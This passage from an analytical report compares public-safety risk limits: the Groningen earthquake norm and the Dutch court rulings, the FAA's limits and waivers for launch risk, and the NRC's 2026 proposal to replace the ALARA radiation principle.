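The minister's defence relied on SodM's April 2017 advice that no existing model could determine what level of production would meet the norm. SodM objected that NAM's calculations left out the risk from falling objects such as chimneys, indirect deaths (for example, from a dike breached by an earthquake), and the possible benefit of spreading production evenly over the year. It also said the calculations might overstate the strength of some types of building.

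The judgment, Raad van State's *Besluit over gaswinning in Groningen moet opnieuw* (2017), found none of these objections decisive. NAM had calculated the risk from falling objects separately, and the minister had not explained why that made a usable estimate impossible. Dike failures were outside the norm, which covered only the collapse of buildings. Leaving out a possible benefit made the estimate cautious, which was appropriate given the uncertainty. If the strength of buildings was in doubt, the analysts could use margins or a worst case.

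The court also rejected the minister's substitute for the norm, which was the expectation that the danger would stay at its 2015 level. In the court's view, this showed little about whether that level was acceptable. The fact that nobody died in 2015 didn't show that it was, because a very unsafe situation can go a year without a death.

The strengthening programme could not fill the gap either. Inspectors had finished inspecting only about 1,450 buildings, all of which needed work that had not started. Nobody could say how many buildings would eventually need strengthening or how long it would take.

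The court annulled both decisions on 15 November 2017 and gave the minister a year to take a new one. The minister had to assess the risk against the norm, or find and explain another way of taking people's safety into account. He also had to explain why the demand for gas should determine the minimum level of production, and how that demand could be reduced. The court let NAM continue producing at 21.6 billion cubic metres in the meantime, because annulment alone would have revived a 2007 plan that set no limit on production.

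The ruling gave a non-statutory number considerable legal effect. Having chosen a calculated risk as the test, the minister could not stop using it merely because the calculation became difficult. The court demanded particularly good reasons from the minister because the earthquakes affected the rights to life, privacy and property. The judges did not find that anyone's risk exceeded one in 100,000, and such a finding alone would not have allowed them to close the field.

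### From ruling to phase-out

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2017), the minister promised to talk to residents and local officials before deciding again. On 8 January 2018 an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 hit the village of Zeerijp. On 29 March the cabinet decided to end extraction from the field as soon as possible. It planned to build a large nitrogen plant, move industrial users to other fuels and reduce exports.

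One reason the cabinet gave for closing the field was that it no longer saw strengthening buildings on a massive scale as a lasting solution for the region. The norm contributed to the closure to that extent, because continued extraction under it required strengthening thousands of houses, and the government came to see that work as harmful in itself.

An act of October 2018 provided that from 2019 the minister would set a strategy for each year's production instead of consenting to NAM's plan. Since December 2018 the minister has also had a statutory duty to take all reasonable measures to prevent the extraction from harming safety. This duty made the state responsible for strengthening buildings, but it sets no numeric limit. The norm gained a more direct legal role in July 2023, when the Temporary Groningen Act began to entitle owners in the programme to a formal decision on whether their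 building met it. Owners who disagree with the decision can challenge it in court.

### How many houses fail

Whether a house meets the norm depends on a chain of models. The first links production to earthquakes, the next links earthquakes to ground movement, and the last estimates how likely each type of building is to collapse and kill someone. An error or revision in any of these models can change how many houses fail the norm.

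The Meijdam committee's reports show how sensitive the result is to the estimate of ground acceleration. Experts estimated that the weakest type of house reaches the one-in-100,000 risk limit at roughly 0.15 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity and the figure is the ground acceleration exceeded on average once in 475 years. In June 2015 the committee's own estimate of the peak acceleration was about 25% below the one in the draft building guideline. If the guideline gave 0.18 g for such a house, the house would fail, but the committee's method would give 0.135 g and the house would pass.

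The strength of the houses was also in doubt. In a laboratory in Pavia, Italy, researchers repeatedly shook a copy of a 1970s Groningen terraced house at accelerations of up to 0.32 g. The house was damaged but did not collapse, even partially. This suggests that some of the early estimates were too pessimistic, although one test of a fairly modern house does not prove that older ones are safe.

In June 2018 NAM produced a new assessment based on the planned phase-out. It found no building with a risk above one in 10,000. The numbers of buildings above one in 100,000, assuming no strengthening, were as follows.

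| Year | Failing buildings, average winter | Failing buildings, cold winter |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,478 | 2,521 |
| 2020 | 1,354 | 2,164 |
| 2021 | 1,109 | 1,726 |
| 2022 | 678 | 1,197 |
| 2023 | 225 | 466 |

A cold winter raises the count because people burn more gas and NAM has to extract more. Better modelling alone cannot account for the fall from "5,000 or more" in the 2016 plan to 1,478, because the two assessments also assumed different amounts of production.

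The official programme, at 11,671 buildings, was much larger than the new count. The government gave priority to the 1,478 failing buildings and added 721 that were attached to them or of the same construction type. On the advice of SodM and the Mining Council, another advisory body, it applied an extra margin for uncertainty, which brought in 7,034 buildings that passed the norm according to the model. Another 2,438 were already in the programme because their owners had been advised to strengthen them.

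Engineers would check each house on the list against the technical guideline for earthquake-resistant building, and a house that met it needed no further work. Residents whose houses were not on the list could report them as unsafe. The model therefore mainly determined the order of assessments, a more modest use than determining which houses were safe.

### The 2019 ruling: the norm survives

The minister's new decision in November 2018 applied the norm again and allowed gas extraction of about 19.4 billion cubic metres in a year of average temperature. Residents, action groups and local authorities appealed again, and this time many of them challenged the norm itself. The Raad van State addressed their arguments in *Uitspraak 201810054/1/A1* (2019).

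Several appellants argued that the figure should be one in a million, as it was for industry, because human activity causes these earthquakes. The court held that the minister had discretion and could reasonably apply one in 100,000, the usual figure for risks such as storms and floods. It found that neither the human cause nor the large number of people exposed required the stricter figure. The court was reviewing whether the minister's choice was reasonable, so the ruling does not establish that one in a million would have been wrong.

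Others objected that the norm covered only deaths and left out years of fear, stress and damage. The court agreed that safety involved more than the risk of death, but held that the minister had accounted for the other harms by deciding to end extraction as soon as possible.

Local authorities wanted the minister to add up the risks to a person who lives near both a fault and a chemical plant. A panel of professors had advised against it because Dutch safety policy does not add up risks elsewhere, and the court accepted that advice. This approach is consistent, but it does not account for the combined risk to a person exposed to both dangers.

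The appellants also attacked NAM's model, citing a remark by SodM that it did not rest on strong knowledge. The court replied that SodM had recommended using the model with a margin, and that the programme did so. The minister gave four reasons to think the count of failing buildings too high:

- NAM had assumed more production for 2018–2019 than the minister allowed.
- It had also assumed more production for the previous year than had taken place.
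- It had left out strengthening already carried out.
- It had assumed that people never leave the building, without the committee's adjustment for time spent there.

These are good reasons to think the estimate is cautious on those four points, but they don't show whether the model correctly relates production to earthquakes, which was the harder scientific question.

The court also let the temporary level of one in 10,000 stand, on condition that the remaining buildings reached the norm within a reasonable time. It acknowledged that the programme had gone badly and stalled for a long period. By the hearing in April 2019, inspectors had surveyed half of the 1,478 priority buildings and assessed about a third. Builders were working on just over 100 and had finished 80. The court accepted the minister's expectation that the rest would follow within a reasonable time, but said the minister would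 have to check this again when setting production for the next year.

The minister lost on one subject, the speed of the phase-out. The decision had promised that all 170 large industrial users would stop using Groningen gas by 2022. Soon afterwards the minister limited the promise to the nine largest, although the others together used about 2 billion cubic metres a year. The court found the reasons for this change too general and made the same criticism of the plans for exports and greenhouse farming. It still accepted the production level for 2018–2019, because demand could not have fallen much that year.

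In September 2019 the minister lowered production for the following gas year to 11.8 billion cubic metres and brought forward the end of regular extraction from about 2030 to 2022.

### The inquiry and the closure

In February 2023, a parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded that the authorities and the oil companies had structurally ignored the interests of the people of Groningen, and that revenue and gas supply had long counted for more than safety. The state had earned more than €360 billion from the field.

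In the 2017 case, local authorities argued that the minister could not be impartial, because the state both regulated the gas and profited from it. The judges rejected this, since the rule against bias targets improper motives such as personal interest, and public revenue is a legitimate public interest. The inquiry could consider the broader question of whether that interest had received too much weight. A numeric norm might have exposed the problem earlier, but the government had none for these earthquakes until 2015, after more than fifty years of extraction.

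NAM stopped regular production on 1 October 2023, and an act that took effect in April 2024 closed the field permanently. Earthquakes can continue for years because the pressure underground is still evening out.

### What the norm achieved

Most of the fall in production had causes other than the norm. The court imposed the ceiling of 27 billion cubic metres before the norm was in use. The minister made the next two cuts while maintaining that nobody could calculate whether the norm was met. The decision to close the field was political and, by NAM's figures, went further than the norm required.

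Those cuts probably improved safety more than the building work did, at least in the early years. NAM's 2018 assessment implied that lower production alone would bring roughly 1,250 buildings within the norm between 2019 and 2023. It also estimated a 10% chance of an earthquake at least as strong as Huizinge in 2022 under the phase-out, compared with about 20% if production stayed at 24 billion cubic metres. These model results are subject to the uncertainty that SodM had pointed out, but the finding that lower production reduces the risk is well supported.

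The norm mattered more for individual houses. It set a target and an order of priority for the strengthening programme, and later gave owners a decision they could contest. It also gave the court a standard for judging the minister's actions in 2017.

The norm's numeric limit has not changed since 2015, but it lost force, mainly because the strengthening of buildings was delayed. Existing buildings are customarily given five years from a norm's adoption to meet it, and that period ended in late 2020 with much of the work undone. After the inquiry, the cabinet aimed to finish by 2028, and the strengthening was still under way in 2026.

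## The US limit on public risk from rocket launches

The US limit on launch risk binds the launch company directly, whereas the Groningen norm guided a minister's decisions and residents had to sue to make the minister apply it. A rocket may not take off if the calculated risk to the public is above the limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, can waive the limit for a particular flight or rewrite it. Federal law gives the FAA the job of both promoting commercial launches and protecting the public from them.

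### Expected casualties

The main limit is on expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if the company could repeat it many times under the same conditions. For each populated area, analysts multiply the chance that the rocket fails, the chance that its debris then lands there, and the average number of casualties if it does. They then add the results for all areas.

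Suppose a rocket with a 2% chance of failing flies past a town and a city.

| Area | Chance of failure | Chance that debris then lands there | Average casualties if it does | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| City | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.00004 |
| Total | | | | 0.00009 |

At this level of risk, about 11,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. A full analysis also covers toxic gases and "far field blast overpressure", the pressure wave from an explosion, which in some weather can break windows far from the launch pad.

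Unlike an F-N curve, the total does not distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. The FAA therefore uses a second measure, conditional expected casualties, which is the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. For the rocket in the table, leaving out the 2% chance of failure gives 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.0005 × 4 = 0.0045.

### The limits in Part 450

The current limits are in Part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may start a flight only if it meets all of them, and launching otherwise violates its licence.

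| Who is at risk | Measure | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any one member of the public | Chance of becoming a casualty | 1 in a million |
| Staff of neighbouring launch operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any one of those staff | Chance of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Chance of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in a million |

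The same limits apply separately to a spacecraft's return from orbit. The total risk to the public excludes people in aircraft, who have their own limit.

The rocket in the example meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it must also meet a rule on accidents with many victims. If conditional expected casualties exceed 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator must either be able to abort the flight, for example by destroying the rocket, or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. This requirement applies to the example rocket because its conditional expected casualties are 0.0045.

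These limits apply per launch, whereas the Dutch limits apply per year. If a site launched fifty rockets a year and each imposed the maximum risk on the same house, a resident's yearly chance of death or serious injury would be 1 in 20,000. Collective risk also adds up across launches. The FAA licensed more than 200 commercial space operations in fiscal year 2025, according to FLYING. If 200 operations had each reached the collective limit, the expected number of casualties for the year would have been 0.02, equivalent to one every fifty years. Most operations probably fall well below the limit, but the total risk the rules allow still rises in proportion to the number of launches.

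The FAA lets an operator propose its own method for calculating the risk, whereas the Dutch government prescribes a single program. The method must use accurate data and give results at least as cautious as valid benchmarks, such as past accidents. Much of the argument between companies and the FAA is about how much proof a method needs.

### From three ceilings to one

In 1999 the FAA set its first limit at 30 expected casualties per million launches, counting only debris. It took the number from the US Air Force, which ran the main launch sites. In 2000 it proposed a limit of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gases and blast combined. Companies objected that this was too low. The FAA considered a higher combined limit but decided it would be hard to justify without historical data. In 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million (Federal Register, 2014), so a launch could lawfully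 reach 90 in a million in total.

In 2010 the Air Force and NASA both moved to a combined limit of 100 in a million. The FAA proposed the same limit in July 2014 and adopted it in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), which took effect on 19 September that year. The FAA reasoned that Congress had told it to regulate only as far as safety required, and that two expert agencies had found no reason for a stricter limit. The old ceilings had also obstructed NASA's plans to use commercial rockets to supply the International Space Station. The FAA estimated that the change would make 38 waivers unnecessary over ten years and save companies and the government $8.3 million to $16.7 million.

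The change loosened the limit in three ways:

- The permitted total rose from 90 to 100 in a million.
- A launch that was dangerous mainly because of debris could now use the whole allowance for that one hazard, where the old ceiling had stopped it at 30.
- The FAA wrote the new limit as 1 × 10⁻⁴, with one significant digit, so results up to 149 in a million round down and pass.

The rule was even looser for missions that return a spacecraft. Launch and return had previously shared a debris risk limit of 30 in a million, and each now had its own limit of 100 in a million.

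ACTA, a company that had developed its own launch-risk software, objected to the rounding. It calculated that the effective limit would be 50% above Air Force and NASA practice, and called the difference between 100 and 149 in a million "real and significant". The FAA replied that nobody can calculate the risk that precisely. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet estimates from valid methods of its chance of failing on the next flight still ranged from under 2% to over 4%. Expected casualties are proportional to that chance, so in the example above, raising it from 2% to 4% doubles the total to 0.00018, which is over the limit.

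The FAA was right that the risk estimates are uncertain, but uncertainty alone does not favour the looser reading of the limit, since the true risk may as easily be twice the estimate as half of it. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which also has one significant digit and would have ruled out launches with an estimated risk of 95 in a million or more. The FAA rejected that limit as too precise, although a cut-off at 149 in a million also separates launches whose risks nobody can tell apart.

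A record without casualties is weak evidence that the higher limit is safe. The Air Force made its change after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit. If every one of them had carried a risk of 100 in a million, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.5. The FAA used similar reasoning when Orbital Sciences, a launch company, asked for a looser limit on individual risk. It replied that a few thousand launches without a casualty were to be expected at a risk of one in a million and did not justify a higher limit. It also rejected a request from Blue Origin, another launch company, to raise the collective limit to 1 in 1,000.

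Part 450, which the FAA issued in December 2020, kept the collective limit of 1 in 10,000 but tightened other parts of the rules. The old individual limit of one in a million applied to each of three hazards separately, and the new one covers all three together. Part 450 also counts people on ships towards the collective limit. The old limit excluded them, as the FAA (2016) noted when SpaceX asked for relief from the separate rule that protected them. Companies with older licences could keep working under the previous rules until 10 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*.

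### Waivers

A company that cannot meet a limit can petition the FAA for a waiver. The FAA may grant one only if it finds, among other things, that the waiver would not jeopardise public health and safety or the safety of property. This test has no numeric threshold, so the FAA decides case by case how far a launch may exceed the limit.

By February 2013, at least four commercial launches had flown with permission to exceed a risk ceiling of 30 in a million. The FAA wrote in 2016 that the risk it allowed under waivers had always been lower than the risk the government had previously accepted for its own launches. Military launch ranges had allowed some government spacecraft to return at a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

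The first commercial flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule, in 2010, had a combined risk of 47 in a million for launch and return. The FAA granted a waiver because the launch and return risks were each below 30 in a million, and because SpaceX would check the capsule's condition in orbit before deciding to bring it back. The 2016 rule made it general practice to treat launch and return separately.

In 2013 SpaceX asked to exceed the blast ceiling with a new version of its Falcon 9 rocket. The FAA agreed but capped the risk from all hazards at 100 in a million. In preliminary calculations, the risk was below that cap only about 40% of the time in September, according to the FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013). The waiver still restricted when SpaceX could launch. The FAA also allowed a risk of up to 218 in a million for a 2014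 test flight of NASA's Orion capsule, but later said it had wrongly counted debris that would fall after the vehicle had reached orbit.

Waivers continued under the higher limit. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) records that SpaceX requested one for Starship rocket flights that almost reach orbit. The FAA classes these flights as suborbital, so a single limit of 1 in 10,000 covers everything from lift-off to landing. A flight that goes slightly faster and enters orbit has separate limits for launch and return.

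Blue Origin argued in the 2016 rulemaking that frequent waivers leave companies unsure what the real limit is, and that the FAA should raise the published limit to match its practice. The FAA replied that a general limit should be stricter than what an agency might accept in unusual circumstances. That is a good reason to have waivers, but only if they stay rare, and the FAA had just raised the collective limit partly because it expected to keep granting waivers from the old one.

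### The SN8 launch

On 9 December 2020, SpaceX launched SN8, a Starship prototype, from Boca Chica, Texas, even though the FAA had refused its request for a waiver to exceed the maximum public risk (Levin and Bachman, 2021, *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball*). The unresolved risk was from far field blast overpressure. The rocket exploded on landing but hurt nobody and damaged no one else's property.

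*SpaceX gets FAA warning* (Forrester, 2021) reports that the FAA later said SpaceX had ignored two warnings from the software used to assess the launch. SpaceX answered that the software was often inaccurate or too conservative. It may have been right, but its licence did not allow it to act on its own estimate after the FAA had rejected the request. Even a launch at many times the risk limit would almost never harm anyone, so the lack of injuries does not show that SpaceX's estimate was right.

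The FAA suspended all testing at Boca Chica that could affect public safety. It required SpaceX to investigate the incident, including the company's safety culture and decision-making, and lifted the suspension after approving the corrective measures. SpaceX had planned to fly the next prototype, SN9, on 28 January 2021, and flew it on 2 February. According to SpaceNews, the FAA said it expected to take no further enforcement action.

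Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former senior adviser in the FAA's space office, said of SpaceX, "They took a calculated risk with your life and property." He warned that the FAA would lose credibility with Congress if it did not enforce its licences. George Nield, who had led the same office for ten years, called the result a good one in *Another Starship Test Ends With a Bang* (2021), because the two sides had agreed on a safe way to proceed. The suspension forced SpaceX to change its procedures, but SN9 flew only five days later than planned, a small penalty for a company that had knowingly launched without the required approval. Weak enforcement made the limit less effective even though its numeric value did not change.

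### The 2025 executive order and the 2026 proposals

On 13 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which aims to speed up licensing and greatly increase the number of American launches by 2030. It directed the transportation secretary to reconsider Part 450 and, where the law allowed, to amend or rescind it.

The first major proposal, on 30 July 2026, would waive requirements under 13 statutes, most of them environmental, for launch licences and launch sites, according to *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026). This would greatly widen the use of waivers in space licensing, but it is separate from the test for exceeding the limits on public risk.

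Five proposals to amend Part 450 followed on 5 October. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) lists their subjects as lightning, physical containment, methods of safety analysis, blast analysis and electronic applications. The department said the proposals would cut duplicate analyses and give operators more flexibility while maintaining safety standards.

The FAA proposed three more changes on 9 November, with comments due by 9 December. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes them in detail. All three concern the rule on accidents with many victims, and none would raise the limit on collective or individual risk.

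The first proposal would help operators whose vehicles could fall from orbit uncontrolled through natural drag. Instead of calculating conditional expected casualties, an operator could show that the vehicle would break into pieces unlikely to injure several people at once. If fifty pieces survive, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one person, conditional expected casualties are 0.005, five times the threshold. Yet if the pieces land independently, the chance that they hit two or more people is only about 1 in 80,000. The proposal would allow some returns that the present calculation rules out, but it fits the purpose of the rule better, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 would still apply.

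The second would let an operator turn off its ability to abort during one phase of flight and turn it back on for a later one. Currently, an operator may stop relying on flight abort only when the conditions for doing without it hold for the rest of the flight.

The third changes how operators calculate casualties when a rocket goes off course. The limit is 0.01 conditional expected casualties, and the FAA says applicants disagree about what to count. Some calculate separate figures for flights that the operator aborts and flights that stray too far, while others calculate only one of the two. The new rule would require one average for both outcomes. Suppose the operator aborts 90% of such flights, with 0.002 expected casualties, and the remaining 10% stray, with 0.05. If the two figures are judged separately, the one for stray flights exceeds the limit. If the average reflects how likely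 each outcome is, it is 0.0068, which is within the limit. The new method would be stricter than counting only the aborted flights, though. The FAA calls it a clarification and estimates that it would save each operator $1,347.

All these amendments were still proposals in early December 2026. A broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026).

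### Should the limit rise?

The fullest case for change comes from the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), a group of industry and government representatives that the FAA set up to review Part 450. In its March 2026 report, the committee asked the FAA to consider higher limits. It argued that the present limits date from decisions made at government launch sites more than fifteen years ago, and that analysts now have better data and methods. Strict limits on flying over land push most launches out to sea, often along the same routes, and may make inland launch sites impossible. The committee also complained that the FAA had added ships to the calculation without raising the limit to account for them, so some operations that were lawful under the old rules might not be lawful now.

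The committee's technical objection to the rule on accidents with many victims is stronger. Conditional expected casualties do not account for how unlikely a failure is, so even a very reliable spacecraft can exceed the threshold because its route home crosses populated land. Destroying a returning capsule would scatter debris and kill any crew. Proving a capsule's reliability could take 87,000 flights without a failure, and the FAA had licensed only 54 returns from orbit. The committee wanted an immediate waiver for all returning spacecraft, which goes much further than the FAA's November proposal.

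It also proposed replacing the threshold in the regulation with a requirement that the risk of such accidents be "extremely remote", and moving the number into an advisory circular. This would turn a legal limit into guidance. Operators would gain flexibility, but the FAA could change the number without the public rulemaking that a change to Part 450 requires.

The main safety argument against relaxing these rules is that failure probabilities are least certain for new rockets. In its 2016 rule, the FAA gave the example of a vehicle with two successful flights and no failures. The agency's standard method put the chance of failure at 28%, with about a one in five chance that the true figure was at least twice as high. A threshold that leaves out the chance of failure protects people when that estimate is wrong. Better data could justify a more accurate calculation, but they would not by themselves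 justify exposing the public to more risk. Raising the collective limit to cover risk to people on ships would also let an operator expose people on land to the additional risk.

The growth in launches is another reason for caution, because the total risk can rise even if the limit per launch does not. The FAA suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with each mission's limit depending on how much the rocket can carry. Some committee members were interested, but the committee did not unanimously agree on any approach.

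## US radiation dose limits and the duty to go below them

Unlike the limits on launch risk, US radiation rules have long required operators to do more than stay below a limit. Nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material must keep each person's dose under a fixed limit and as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Both duties are legally binding, though only the dose limit is numeric. In 2025 President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, to reconsider this approach. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish the ALARA requirement but keep the dose limits.

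### The limits and the risk they allow

Part 20 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's dose to 0.1 rem (100 millirem) a year from any one licence holder. A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for the harm different types of radiation do to different organs. The public limit excludes natural background radiation and a person's own medical treatment.

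Some injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a certain dose, so a limit set below that dose prevents them. For cancer, the NRC uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), under which the risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 in 10,000 per rem. Multiplying this figure by each dose limit gives the risk at that limit. The table also includes a lower figure, which the NRC calls a constraint, for radioactive emissions to the air.

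| | Dose per year | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Risk from long exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker limit | 5 rem | 1 in 400 | 10% over 40 years |
| Public limit | 100 millirem | 1 in 20,000 | 0.35% over 70 years |
| Air emissions, proposed constraint | 25 millirem | 1 in 80,000 | 0.09% over 70 years |
| Air emissions, current constraint | 10 millirem | 1 in 200,000 | 0.035% over 70 years |

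By this measure the limits are loose. The risk from a year at the public limit is fifty times the Dutch limit for hazardous sites, although a radiation-induced cancer usually appears many years later. When the NRC last thoroughly revised Part 20, in 1991, it aimed for radiation workers to face about the same risk of death as workers in other industries. The 1 in 400 risk from a year at the 5 rem limit is higher than the yearly risk in even the most dangerous common jobs, so meeting that aim requires doses far below the limit. The NRC reports that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits, and it attributes this to dose-reduction efforts that generally follow ALARA. Much of the protection has therefore come from the duty to go below the limits.

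The model is hard to test at low doses. Studies of atomic bomb survivors show cancer risk rising in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the effect is too small to detect because about 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, the model predicts 5 extra deaths on top of about 2,000, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 40. Cells can repair some radiation damage, so the true risk at low doses may be lower than the model implies. However, a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

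### Pressure on the limits since 1991

The 1991 revision largely followed the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body. The ICRP was lowering its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to 2 rem a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 5 rem in any one year, but the NRC kept its limit at 5 rem. In 2012 NRC staff proposed to prepare the case for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. The commissioners did approve work on updating the methods for calculating doses, but the NRC ended that work in 2016, after most commenters doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

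Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to raise the worker limit to 10 rem, give the public the same limit and abolish ALARA, arguing that low doses of radiation are good for health. The NRC denied them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for this theory and no authoritative scientific body that supported it as a basis for regulation. The two main limits have stayed the same for 35 years, although experts recommended tightening them.

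### A duty without a stopping point

ALARA requires a licence holder to make every reasonable effort to reduce doses as far as is practical. In 2021 the NRC explained that a licence holder complies if it takes reasonable measures to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them. It need not reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method.

Part 20 has no test for how much expense is too much, whereas British law at least has gross disproportion. US companies set their own figures for what they will spend to avoid one person-rem, which is 1 rem to one person or 0.1 rem to each of ten. The NRC found that these figures vary widely and are generally well above its own, which is $5,200 in 2014 dollars.

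### The executive order and the proposed rule

Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on 23 May 2025. It told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and LNT, and specifically to consider "determinate radiation limits". It said that models with no safe threshold "lack sound scientific basis". According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the NRC had 18 months to complete its new rules, until late November 2026.

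The NRC had planned to publish its proposed radiation rule in April 2026. It released the text on 1 July, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), and took comments until 31 August. The NRC has to respond to significant comments before it can issue a final rule, which may differ from the proposal.

The NRC did not accept the order's account of the science. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative that was both ready for use and supported by experts. It also decided against relying on determinate limits alone, under which a licence holder would only have to show that doses were below the limit. That approach would make sense for cancer only if scientists had identified a safe dose.

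The NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which a company must take more precautions as doses approach the limit. For example, employers must already train workers who expect to receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who expect more than 500 millirem.

Further guidance would set out when companies may stop reducing doses. One acceptable method would be to compare the cost of a safety measure with $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids, or about $10 million per death avoided at 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. For example, a company would have grounds to leave out a shield that cost more than $10,400 if it would save ten workers 0.2 rem each, or 2 person-rem in total. For the public, a company could skip this analysis where the projected dose is below 25 millirem.

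This test would preserve part of ALARA, but in a weaker legal form. The proposed regulation requires companies to keep doses "within the limits", and the cost test would appear only in guidance, as one way to comply. The test would also be less demanding than the British duty, because a company could reject a measure whose cost only slightly exceeded its benefit.

### The numbers that would change

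The NRC proposed to keep the worker limit of 5 rem and the public limit of 0.1 rem but to loosen many of the related provisions.

| Provision | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above the worker limit, planned in advance | Up to 10 rem a year, with a lifetime cap of 25 rem on such doses | Second route: up to 10 rem a year, if the five-year total is no more than 25 rem |
| Higher public limit on application | Up to 500 millirem a year | No fixed maximum |
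| Dose rate in areas open to the public | 2 millirem in any hour | No hourly limit |
| Air-emissions constraint | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year |
| Dose to someone caring for a hospital patient | 500 millirem, or more with an exemption | 2 rem |
| Calculated public dose in some reactor accidents (guidance) | 2.5 or 6.3 rem | 10 rem |

No company has used the existing procedure for exceeding the worker limit since its introduction in 1991. It requires the worker's lifetime dose history, and the NRC treats it as a measure for exceptional circumstances. The new route would require records for only five years, along with written authorisation from the company itself. The NRC argues that annual limits are a practical way of controlling lifetime dose, so a worker can safely use allowance left over from earlier years. This follows from the linear model, in which cancer risk depends only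 on the total dose. But the extra dose would not count against the ordinary allowance in later years, so a worker who had just received 10 rem could receive another 5 rem the next year. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not use the new route.

The change to the public limit could matter more. The current option to request a higher limit was intended for facilities that already existed in 1991 and could not easily meet the standard that was new then. The proposal would open the option to any applicant and remove its 500-millirem maximum. Applicants would have to show why they needed the higher limit and why people would still be safe. The NRC expects to approve such requests mainly for short periods or small populations, but the proposed text contains neither restriction.

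The NRC would learn of fewer breaches. Under this provision, a company would have to report an unplanned dose above the 5-rem worker limit only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 25 rem. A worker who received 1 rem a year for four years and then 8 rem by accident would have a total of 12 rem, so the company would not have to file that report even though it had exceeded the limit. The NRC proposed a similar five-year test for doses to the public.

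The NRC called the 10-millirem constraint on air emissions excessively cautious. But its evidence includes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 412 facilities, which found that most caused doses of no more than 1 millirem a year and none caused more than 10, so those facilities could evidently meet the constraint. The change depends partly on the EPA, which must decide whether the NRC's rules still provide the "ample margin of safety" that the Clean Air Act requires.

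### The Department of Energy acts first

The Department of Energy, which sets radiation rules for its own sites, moved faster than the NRC. It removed ALARA from its framework in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department said it did this partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens".

### Arguments for and against ending ALARA

The main argument for eliminating ALARA is that it gives companies and inspectors no clear stopping point. The NRC says that the test of reasonableness gradually turned into an expectation that companies would use any available means of reducing doses, however small the gain, and that ALARA is open to inconsistent enforcement. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" (American Nuclear Society, *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*). Nieh expected little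 change at large existing reactors but thought that companies could design and build small new ones faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, including the parts unrelated to ALARA, would save industry about $9.5 million a year. This figure excludes benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and faster construction of new reactors could be worth much more. But the estimate offers little support for the view that ALARA costs existing licence holders a lot.

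The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), accused the NRC of yielding to political pressure and pointed out that it had confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening the protections. The objection has force because, if risk is proportional to dose, avoiding 1 rem prevents as much expected harm below the limit as above it. The NRC can reply that some reductions cost more than they are worth, which is consistent with the model. That is a good argument for weighing dose reductions under ALARA against their cost, but a weaker one for abolishing ALARA. The NRC considered clarifying the principle instead and concluded that this would not solve the problem permanently.

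McDermott reports that the NRC also defended the change by saying that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That claim is hard to reconcile with a model that assumes no dose is safe and that, on the NRC's own figures, gives a 0.35% risk of fatal cancer from lifetime exposure at the public limit.

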